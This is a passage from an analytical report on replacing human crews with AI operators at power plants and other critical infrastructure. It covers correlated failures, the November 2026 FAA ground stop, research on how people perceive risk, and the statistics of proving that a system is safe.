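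Shared failures would also make those quiet years weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the 50 plants ran for ten years, or 500 plant-years, without a failure. If the true failure rate was 1 per cent a year and failures were independent, the chance of such a record would be about 0.7 per cent, so it would be good evidence that the true rate was lower. If failures were fully shared, the chance would be 90 per cent, and the record would show very little. A supplier that advertised 500 plant-years without an accident would then have only ten years of relevant experience.

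Most real cases lie in between. Engineers often model them with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If a tenth of each plant's 1 per cent annual risk came from a cause common to all 50, they would all fail together about once in 1,000 years. That is rare, but vastly more likely than if the plants failed independently, so even a small shared fraction accounts for nearly all the risk of a simultaneous failure.

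AI operators that share a flaw may still fail at different times. If they all misjudged kelp on intake screens, for example, each would make the mistake only when kelp reached its plant. They would fail together only if something triggered the flaw everywhere at once, such as a bad update, a particular date or a disturbance on a shared grid. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The software was not an AI operator, but an AI operator could receive updates in much the same way.

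### Different software with the same mistakes

The obvious precaution is to buy from several suppliers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how well this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked independently to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile defence system, all to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

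The individual programs were good, and six of them never failed. But in 1,255 test cases, more than one version failed, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two of those cases, eight versions failed together. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they had never discussed it with each other.

Variety still helps, because two different programs fail together less often than two identical copies. But the experiment shows that engineers cannot multiply the two programs' failure rates to get the chance that both fail. The programs were small and conventional, and students wrote them, so the factor of ten does not carry over to AI operators.

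More recent evidence suggests that language models have a similar problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

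These tests used written questions, so the pattern might not hold for an AI operator trained by reinforcement learning on one plant's simulator. For language models, however, the finding weakens two safeguards. Plants that chose different suppliers might still fail on the same unusual event, and a second model that checked the first one's commands might approve its mistakes.

Human crews are not independent either, because operators at different plants learn from the same manuals and simulators and can pick up the same false rule, as at Three Mile Island. Shifts still differ in experience and temperament, as the split among the Halden crews showed. Nobody has measured the equivalent of a beta factor for crews and AI operators on the same faults, so we don't know how large the difference between them is.

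### Correcting every plant at once

Sharing a system also has a large advantage, because engineers can correct it everywhere at once. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo sent its whole fleet an update on how to handle regional outages. No taxi company could have taught thousands of human drivers a new procedure so quickly. The nuclear industry was much slower to spread the lesson of Davis-Besse's stuck valve, which had still not reached the crew at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

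Correcting a flaw by software update can prevent considerable harm when the flaw causes accidents at one plant at a time. Suppose again that each of 50 plants has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident from the same flaw, triggered by local events. The first accident would come after about two years on average. If retraining crews at the other 49 plants took five years, there would be about 2.5 more accidents on average in that time. If a software update corrected all 49 within a month, the expected number would be about 0.04. The update would come too late if a single event triggered the flaw everywhere, because all 50 plants would have failed before anyone knew about it.

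Quick correction depends on finding the right cause and on the machines still being able to receive the update. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days. A hasty correction can also introduce a new flaw at every plant. Engineers can reduce that risk by updating a few plants first and monitoring them, though the others then keep the old flaw for longer.

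Sometimes the only quick correction is to stop operating. In November 2026, Waymo suspended motorway driving throughout the United States after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company had allowed its cars on motorways in five of its 13 areas, and it could route them along ordinary streets instead.

Electricity companies have less room to do this. France built its nuclear reactors to a few standard designs. After inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one reactor in late 2021, the operator, EDF, shut down others of similar design for checks. With other reactors closed for ordinary maintenance, more than half of the country's 56 were out of service at one point in 2022. France got through the shortage partly by importing electricity. If an AI operator ran most of a country's power stations and turned out to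 have a serious flaw, the regulator would have to shut the stations down or let them run with the flaw, unless each station still had a crew that could take over.

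## Surveys and behaviour: perceived risk against actual risk

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped nearly all flights in the country from taking off. Three days earlier it had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, where controllers direct aircraft at high altitude. Many people suspected the AI, but the FAA blamed the installation of a router at a remote radio site in Arkansas.

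Perceived risk affects whether regulators, companies and the public will accept human crews or AI. They may keep crews that have more accidents than AI would if they overrate the danger of AI, or replace crews that have fewer if they underrate it.

### The ground stop of November 2026

SMART gives advice, which is the lowest of the three degrees of replacement. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* describes a team near Washington that uses it to analyse about 200 data streams, such as weather and flight paths. The team sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the start-up Air Space Intelligence has a 12-year, $875 million contract for it, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI".

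Some members of Congress had doubts about SMART well before the ground stop. In a letter dated 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had also heard that some safety staff learned of the tool only days before its launch around Washington, or not at all.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the problems with the router to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. When he returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre-optic line, which he did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, and signals from a backup copper line then flooded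 the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres.

Some radar and radio channels kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA let departures resume at 8:15 pm Eastern Time, more than four hours after it had stopped them. Travel Noire, citing Reuters, reports that the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days. The FAA accepted the outage to prevent a major accident, and none occurred.

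#### Suspicion and evidence

Suspicion of SMART started within hours. In *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, Tangermann (2026) asked whether the timing was a coincidence and reported that when a journalist raised SMART, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied, "We're looking at that". Travellers who spoke to Hindustan Times for *Aliens, nukes or cyber sabotage* thought of other possible causes, such as a cyberattack, a terror threat or another failure at Microsoft. The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, also raised fears of a cyberattack, until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted files by mistake (Texas Public Radio, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026).

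The timing justified the question. The country has had two such stops in the 25 years since September 2001, so the chance that one would start within three days of any particular event is about 1 in 1,500. However, an agency that is rebuilding its systems changes something almost every week, so nearly any failure will come soon after some change. The timing pointed even more strongly to the router, which began sending out connection attempts not long after somebody turned it on that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

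Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that Duffy dismissed the idea the same evening because SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the computer systems that controllers use. That was a good reason for doubt, but Duffy had helped to launch SMART, and nobody yet knew what had gone wrong. The FAA gave better evidence two days later, when it said in a statement that L3Harris had disconnected the Arkansas site and a second one in Amarillo, Texas, where it had done similar work about three weeks earlier, and that the network had become stable again.

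The explanation is even more credible given the companies' interests. L3Harris risked being blamed for a bad installation and would have gained from a finding against SMART, but its own investigation found that an incompatibility between two types of router had flooded the network. The FAA and its contractor disagree about who was at fault, but neither attributes the flood to AI.

Doubts about SMART continued nonetheless. In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) thought it unlikely that AI had directly caused the failure and blamed the big technology companies for the public's disbelief. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA on 24 November that they had still received no substantive proof that anyone had properly validated SMART before its expansion. They described a "crisis of confidence" and asked what would happen to air traffic control if SMART itself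 failed.

MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* adds that, according to the lawmakers, the FAA had expanded the tool 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. Bedford told the House subcommittee that validation was continuing, but he did not name any benchmarks when a congressman asked which ones had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, said that aviation unions contradicted the FAA's assurance that controllers' procedures had not changed.

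These doubts are separate from the ground stop. Even if the router rather than SMART caused that failure, SMART could still give dangerous advice. The results that the FAA published in November are about efficiency and provide little evidence about accidents. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports 180 rerouted flights, which saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each.

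FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA's analysis of the cause was still preliminary in early December. Duffy said that the router was sound and that L3Harris had made the error. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the router, said it believed the device had worked as the installer configured it. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, so the fault probably required an unusual combination of circumstances, as in Perrow's normal accidents. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's supervision of it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris and the government were also arguing over whether the company had handed over its network logs.

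Perceived risk had influenced what people scrutinised as well as what they blamed. In October, politicians were asking how the FAA had tested an advisory tool, while a technician in Arkansas was struggling with the router that would ground flights across the country. Replacing a copper line is dull work, and the earlier installations had given people outside the agency little reason to ask about it.

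### Why perceived risk departs from measured rates

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who later founded the Electric Power Research Institute, tried to estimate how much risk Americans accept in practice. He assumed that long experience had brought each familiar activity to a rough balance between danger and benefit, so its death rate would show what people found acceptable. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money. At similar levels of benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those that others imposed on them, such as electricity supply. The acceptable risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

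The factor of 1,000 is unreliable. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how they handled it. A death rate can also persist because people don't know about it or can't change it, so its persistence doesn't show that they accept it.

Even if the distinction between chosen and imposed risks is sound, it doesn't clearly count against AI. People who live near a chemical plant chose neither the AI operator nor the human crew. Starr's work can explain why they would demand more safety from the plant than from a ski slope. Explaining why they would demand more from an AI than from a crew in the same control room also requires the facts that the AI is new, and that somebody else decided to bring it in and will probably keep the savings.

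Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies that asked people about hazards directly. Participants rated each hazard on many qualities, such as how new it was and how well they could control it. In statistical analysis, most of these qualities fell into two groups, with the ratings in each group rising and falling together. Slovic called one group "dread", which combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. The more a hazard inspired dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated.

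When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students each put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year. Lay people could estimate those deaths reasonably well, but they also considered other things when judging risk, including how many people a single disaster might kill. Part of the gap between the public and the experts therefore came from different definitions of risk, and better information about death rates would not have removed that part.

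An AI operator at a reactor would probably score badly on both groups of qualities. It is new, its reasoning is hard to observe, people living nearby have no control over it, and the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

Slovic also argued that the effects of an accident depend on what people think it signals. A train crash can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because the public thinks it understands trains. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly but turned many people against nuclear power, because they saw it as a warning about the whole technology. A bad router installation is a familiar failure, but if SMART had caused the same four hours of disruption, the consequences for AI in other infrastructure would probably have been much greater.

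Some of that extra alarm would be reasonable, because we learn more from one failure of a new system than from one failure of an old one. Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews have had 50 major accidents in 500,000 facility-years, a rate of 0.0001 a year. Another accident would hardly change that estimate. If an AI operator has one accident in its first 1,000 facility-years, its observed rate is 0.001, ten times as high. This is weak evidence that the AI is less safe, since an AI as safe as the crews would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident in that time. It is still a better reason for concern about the AI than a 51st accident would be for concern about the crews.

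#### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In three of their five experiments, participants used details from applications to predict how well business students had done, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results, some saw how people's predictions compared, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus should depend on the model's predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

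In the first experiment, about two-thirds of the participants who had not seen the model make predictions chose to use it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing the model make mistakes discouraged people from choosing it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. Human predictions on this kind of task had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's, so most people who rejected the model could expect to lose money by doing so.

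Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Together with the evidence on automation bias among operators, this suggests that trust in an AI operator could be too high until its first visible failure and too low afterwards.

Washington's Metro may have gone through something similar when it stopped using automatic driving for fifteen and a half years after the Fort Totten collision. It had good reason to stop at first, but that reason weakened as it repaired and tested its track circuits.

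Dietvorst's participants also had proof that the algorithm did better on average, and a plant owner would lack such proof after an accident. Other copies of the AI operator may share the flaw that caused the accident. It can therefore be sensible to stop using the AI after a single accident, at least until engineers understand the cause.

In a later study, the same three researchers found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A plant's neighbours and staff might likewise accept an AI operator more readily if somebody could override it, and they might feel safer even if that person lacked the time or skill to do so well.

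### How much safer people want machines to be

Studies of automated cars have measured how much extra safety people demand from machines. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk would be acceptable from human-driven cars, and others did so for self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that equal shares of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

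By Waymo's own figures, its cars are roughly five to twenty times as safe as human drivers, depending on the severity of injury. That would meet the lower of the two standards but fall well short of the higher.

In a 2021 paper, also called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan identified two reasons for such demands, aversion to algorithms and people's belief that they drive better than average. The paper reported three studies with 4,566 participants. A driver who thinks she has half as many crashes as the average driver would see a car that is 40 per cent safer than average as less safe than her own driving. Both tendencies proved hard to change.

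Confidence in one's own skill, as with driving, should matter much less at a power station, because hardly anyone compares an AI operator with how well they would run a reactor themselves. It could still matter among managers, if each thinks their own crew is better than the industry average. Any one manager may well be right, but no more than half can have a crew better than the median.

In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten said they would be afraid. That spring, Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. These findings are compatible because a small minority of people in a few cities can account for that many rides. Passengers can also try one ride before deciding whether to take more, but a town cannot briefly try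 out an AI operator at the local chemical plant.

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of US adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. This gap resembles the one Slovic found for nuclear power, but these experts had less claim to know the actual risk, because they were experts in AI rather than in running plants, and many of them make their living from AI. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran a larger survey that year, with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In it, 46 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation.

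Survey questions about cars or AI in general are poor guides to opinion on AI in a control room. Even an answer about "AI at a nuclear plant" would mean little unless the respondent knew whether the software searched maintenance records, as at Diablo Canyon, or opened valves. Opinion can also change a lot while the technology stays much the same. Pew found that 59 per cent of Americans favoured more nuclear power plants in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2020. Starr's work would suggest that a change in how people see the benefits could explain this rise just as well as a change in how they see the risks.

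### Gartner's forecast of an AI shutdown

Consultancies also shape perceived risk. Express Computer reports a Gartner forecast that a misconfigured AI system could shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster suggests the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point. For example, an AI that mistook normal electricity demand for instability might cut power to whole regions unnecessarily.

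The danger is plausible, but the forecast is a consultancy's judgement, and Express Computer's account of it gives no probability, data or method. If Gartner claims only that a shutdown "could" happen, a 2028 without one would not prove it wrong. A shutdown also might not involve a major accident.

The November ground stop came close to this scenario without any AI. An experienced technician forced through a bad configuration and a national service went down. Such errors already happen, so a useful forecast would have to estimate how often they do and whether AI would make them more frequent or harder to reverse. Gartner recommends giving authorised operators an override to take control, and testing changes beforehand in a full simulation of the facility. The override would help only if the plant still had people who knew how to run it. The simulations would help with conventional equipment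 too, if they included faults such as the one in the Arkansas fibre line.

### The cost of being wrong in either direction

Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews run 400 facilities and the rate of major accidents is 0.0001 per facility per year. Over ten years, the expected number of major accidents is 400 × 10 × 0.0001 = 0.4. A regulator has to decide whether to let an AI operator replace all the crews, without knowing whether it would halve or double the accident rate.

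| Decision | Expected accidents if the AI halves the rate | Expected accidents if the AI doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the crews | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Replace them with the AI | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Refusing the better AI leads to 0.2 more expected accidents than accepting it, while accepting the worse one adds 0.4, because doubling an accident rate adds twice as much as halving it removes. Accepting the AI would therefore reduce expected accidents only if the regulator were more than two-thirds sure that it was the better one. If the worse AI multiplied the accident rate by ten instead of two, accepting it would add 3.6 expected accidents, and the regulator would need to be about 95 per cent sure.

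Both mistakes would be hard to see. If accidents were independent, the chance of having none in ten years would be about 45 per cent with the worse AI and about 82 per cent with the better one. A lucky decade could therefore make a bad decision look good, and a single accident could discredit an AI that was preventing others.

#### The case for adopting early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They calculated road deaths over several decades under hundreds of sets of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Over the long run, early introduction saved more lives in nearly every case, and in some cases hundreds of thousands.

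Part of this result arises because a car that is 10 per cent safer than a human driver starts to prevent deaths as soon as it replaces one. The rest depends on engineers using experience from cars on the road to improve the software, so a later start can also slow progress.

Both parts of the argument are weaker for most critical infrastructure. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so a 10 per cent improvement across all cars would save about 4,000 lives for each year that it came sooner. In the example of the 400 facilities, delaying the better AI by a year would add 0.02 expected accidents, or one expected death if each accident killed 50 people. Engineers would also learn far less from the facilities than from cars, because dangerous disturbances are much rarer. Waiting for better evidence would therefore do fairly little harm in this case, but permanently refusing the better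 AI would do more, adding one expected accident over 50 years.

Kalra and Groves also assume that someone can tell when a car has become 10 per cent safer. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to make this possible for common types of crash. For a reactor, a 10 per cent difference would be smaller than the uncertainty in the risk estimate.

#### When demanding a margin is reasonable

People who want a machine to be several times safer than a person may simply be biased, but they may also have allowed for errors in the estimate. Suppose that an engineer's estimate of an AI operator's accident rate has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and that otherwise the true rate is 20 times as high. The expected rate is then

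0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 times the estimate

The AI would have to look almost five times as safe as the crew to be as safe on average. Liu and his colleagues found a similar margin, but the match results only from the invented figures, and their respondents probably made no such calculation. If testing cut the chance of the large error from 20 to 2 per cent, the necessary margin would fall from 4.8 to about 1.4. So a regulator willing to accept a small margin should first ask for better evidence about the worst cases.

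A margin can also account for correlated failures, as in the example of the 50 plants. A country may reasonably accept a slightly higher average number of accidents in return for a much smaller chance of losing most of its power stations at once.

Fairness gives people near a plant another reason to ask for more than equal safety. An owner who replaces a crew saves their wages, while the neighbours bear much of any added risk and may get none of the savings. They could reasonably insist that the change leave them clearly better off, not just equally safe according to someone else's model. But demanding near-perfection would keep them exposed to the crew's mistakes, and if the AI is safer, some of them could die as a result.

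#### Actual risk is also an estimate

The "actual" risk used in comparisons with perceived risk is sometimes only an estimate. The measured rate of car crashes with injuries is reliable enough to treat as known, but the risk of major accidents at nuclear and chemical plants comes from a model with uncertain inputs, some of them chosen by judgement.

Calculated risks can be much less certain than they appear, as with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, one of the first large risk assessments of nuclear power. Its summary compared the chance of dying in a reactor accident with the chance of dying from other hazards, including meteorites, and made it look tiny. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, about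 two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The Three Mile Island accident showed that a stuck valve, a misleading indicator light and poor training could together melt a reactor core. Experts had taken such combinations less seriously than large pipe breaks. The reactor released little radiation, so the accident did not prove that the public had been right to rank nuclear power as the greatest danger. Decades of operation since then have ruled out the largest errors in the risk estimates for human crews. AI operators have no such record, so if people fear them more than a risk model's estimates justify, the error could be in the model.

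## Safety demonstrations: how much proof is needed and what regulators require

A regulator who distrusts a risk model can ask for test results instead. For major accidents, however, no operator, human or AI, could run working plants long enough to build up a convincing record. Engineers therefore rely on simulators, separate equipment that limits what the AI can do, and arguments based on the design. Current laws and guidance allow all three but seldom specify how much proof is enough.

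### The rule of three

If accidents happen at a constant rate of R a year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−RT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below R, an owner needs an accident-free period so long that a facility with rate R would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−RT) = 0.05, so RT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3 / R

Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an accident rate is no higher than a given level takes about three divided by that rate in accident-free years. The better human crew in the risk model was assigned a hypothetical rate of 0.00001 accidents a year, so showing that an AI operator is at least that safe would take 300,000 accident-free facility-years. The 94 US reactors would need about 3,200 years to accumulate that many. A single accident along the way would raise the requirement to about 474,000 facility-years.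 If the public wanted the AI to be five times as safe as the crew, the requirement would be 1.5 million accident-free facility-years.

Human crews have not met this standard either. The world's nuclear power plants have run for some 20,000 reactor-years. Even without any core damage, that record could only have shown a rate below about one in 6,700 years, and three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi alone. Regulators accept crews because of their training, their examinations and the safeguards around them, so it would be inconsistent to demand 300,000 accident-free years from an AI operator and nothing similar from people. What could replace training and examinations when the operator is software is still an open question.

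The same reasoning works for failures per demand. If an operator fails each demand with probability p, the chance of handling n demands without failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3,000 demands. If each demand is a four-hour scenario, one simulator running day and night could supply them in 500 days, and 50 copies of the software running in parallel would need ten days.

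The result holds only for demands like those in the test. Suppose that one in 100 real disturbances is a kind the simulator cannot reproduce, as at Three Mile Island, and that the AI fails in half of those. Its true failure probability is then at least 0.005, five times the limit that 3,000 perfect runs seemed to establish. More runs on the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

### The case against relying on tests

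Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered programs like those that fly an airliner, which should fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

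Finding and correcting faults does not solve this problem, because the worst faults tend to show up first and the later ones cause failures less and less often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also mentions some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

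Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a perfect record proves to somebody who starts with no knowledge of the system. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. The ENEOS column has run under AI control for four years, so the formula gives it only an even chance of four more. That is surely too pessimistic, because engineers know a good deal about the column, its interlocks and the limits on the AI. Most of the confidence therefore comes from that knowledge, and rather little from the four years of operation.

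A good development method is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a company has developed ten products with the same method and all ten met their target, there is still an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh will miss it, according to the corresponding formula, which puts the chance of another success after n successes at (n + 1) / (n + 2).

For automated cars, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the equivalent calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need about twelve and a half years. Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, with 271 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025, a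 speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's statistics count that crash because they include crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

#### Where the argument is weaker

The 1993 argument is strongest for software that must act correctly many times a second. A control-room operator faces serious demands far less often, which reduces the number of tests needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be shown to meet their airliner standard after 16 days of tests, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to test and someone must judge whether each answer was right.

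Both difficulties apply to a reactor operator, but computing power has increased since 1993. If a plant faces one demand a year and may have an accident in no more than one demand in 100,000, engineers need 300,000 simulated demands. At four hours each, these would take 137 years on one simulator or 50 days on 1,000 copies. The number of tests therefore no longer rules out such a demonstration. Its weak point is the assumption that the simulator, including its model of the protection system, behaves like the plant in the one case in 100,000 that matters.

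The required standard may also be lower. Littlewood and Strigini remark that surgeons are known to make errors at some tasks, so a moderately dependable robot could still reduce the risk. If crews fail on one in 100 difficult demands, 300 clean demands would show that an AI does at least as well on that kind of demand. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks they should do so where they can, since they might miss ways to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

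### What a model update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version of the AI operator that engineers tested. If a supplier updates it every three months, each version accumulates at most 23.5 reactor-years of operating experience across all 94 US reactors. Even three months without an accident could not rule out an accident rate of one per reactor every eight years.

A cautious regulator might discard all the earlier evidence after an update, even though engineers normally make updates to improve the model, because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an update introduces a flaw which makes the AI fail on a tenth of its demands, that possibility alone adds 0.001 to its expected failure probability. This is as much as the entire limit that 3,000 tests had established.

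A short retest would remove most of this risk. About 30 representative demands would probably expose a flaw that causes failure one time in ten, though finding one that causes failure one time in 1,000 would again take 3,000. Simulator tests cost little to repeat once engineers have built them, so it makes sense to freeze the model between updates and run the full set on each new version. Years of experience at working plants are much harder to repeat, and a supplier that updates often will never have many years of experience with the current version.

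Some AI systems keep learning while they operate, so they have no fixed version to test. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety at the Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor, contrast these systems with traditional automation, which keeps performing at the level engineers approved. They want the approval process to continue throughout a system's life. Even a model that no longer learns needs this, because pumps wear, sensors drift and the plant slowly becomes less like the simulated one.

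### Limits that the AI cannot change

Engineers usually deal with these difficulties by reducing how much they have to prove about the AI. They let it act only within fixed limits, which a simple, separate protection system enforces. The ENEOS column has limits of this kind, as did the Korean air-handling plant, where fixed code blocked 25 of the agents' 61 commands.

A simple protection system is much easier to check than a trained model because it has readable rules and few parts. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that an accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components interact and their interactions are simple. At Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, engineers backed up the computerised protection system with a second one built from magnetic logic, which contains no software.

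Testing the AI and the protection system separately could reduce the number of test demands needed. With one demand a year and a target of 0.00001 accidents a year, the risk formula allows the AI to fail on one demand in 100 if the protection system fails in only one in 1,000 of the cases where the AI fails. Separate testing takes about 300 demands for the AI and 3,000 for the protection system, or 3,300 in total, compared with 300,000 for testing them together.

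However, this assumes that the AI's failures hardly ever defeat the protection (b is close to zero). To show by testing that b is below 0.001, engineers would have to observe 3,000 AI failures, none of which defeated the protection. An AI that fails on one demand in 100 would need 300,000 demands to produce that many failures, so the saving disappears. Engineers could produce failures faster by putting a deliberately bad operator in the simulator, but the car experiment by Terrosi and colleagues suggests that a better-trained AI fails in different situations, which the protection handles less well.

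Butler and Finelli found the same problem with a different safeguard, which runs three versions of a program and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, each fails once in a million runs, and the program runs every second, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testing that assumption would take as long as the test that the engineers hoped to avoid.

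The case for a low b therefore has to come mainly from the design, such as separate sensors and settings that the AI cannot access. A relief valve that opens under pressure needs no information from the AI. An inspector can check most of these features on site, but such checks do not provide a measured probability.

Protection of this kind also leaves several dangers uncovered:

- An AI that stays within its limits can still cause extra disturbances or wear out equipment.
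- After a pipe leak, nothing simple stands behind the AI.
- On a power grid, disconnecting equipment can spread the fault, as it did in Spain.
- A limit set at each site does not prevent many sites from making the same harmless-looking move at once.

Of these, the hours after a shutdown matter most at a reactor. If a serious leak happens once in 1,000 years, an AI that fails in one leak out of 100 would meet the same target of 0.00001 a year, and 300 simulated leaks could show this. But the simulations would have to include a realistic share of confusing leaks, with stuck valves and misleading instruments, and nobody knows what that share is.

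### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an industry standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels for how reliable a protective function must be. Each level sets a band for the average chance of failing on a demand, if the equipment has to act no more than about once a year, or for dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often or continuously. The columns on testing apply the rule of three to the least strict figure in each band.

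| Level | Chance of failure on a demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 |
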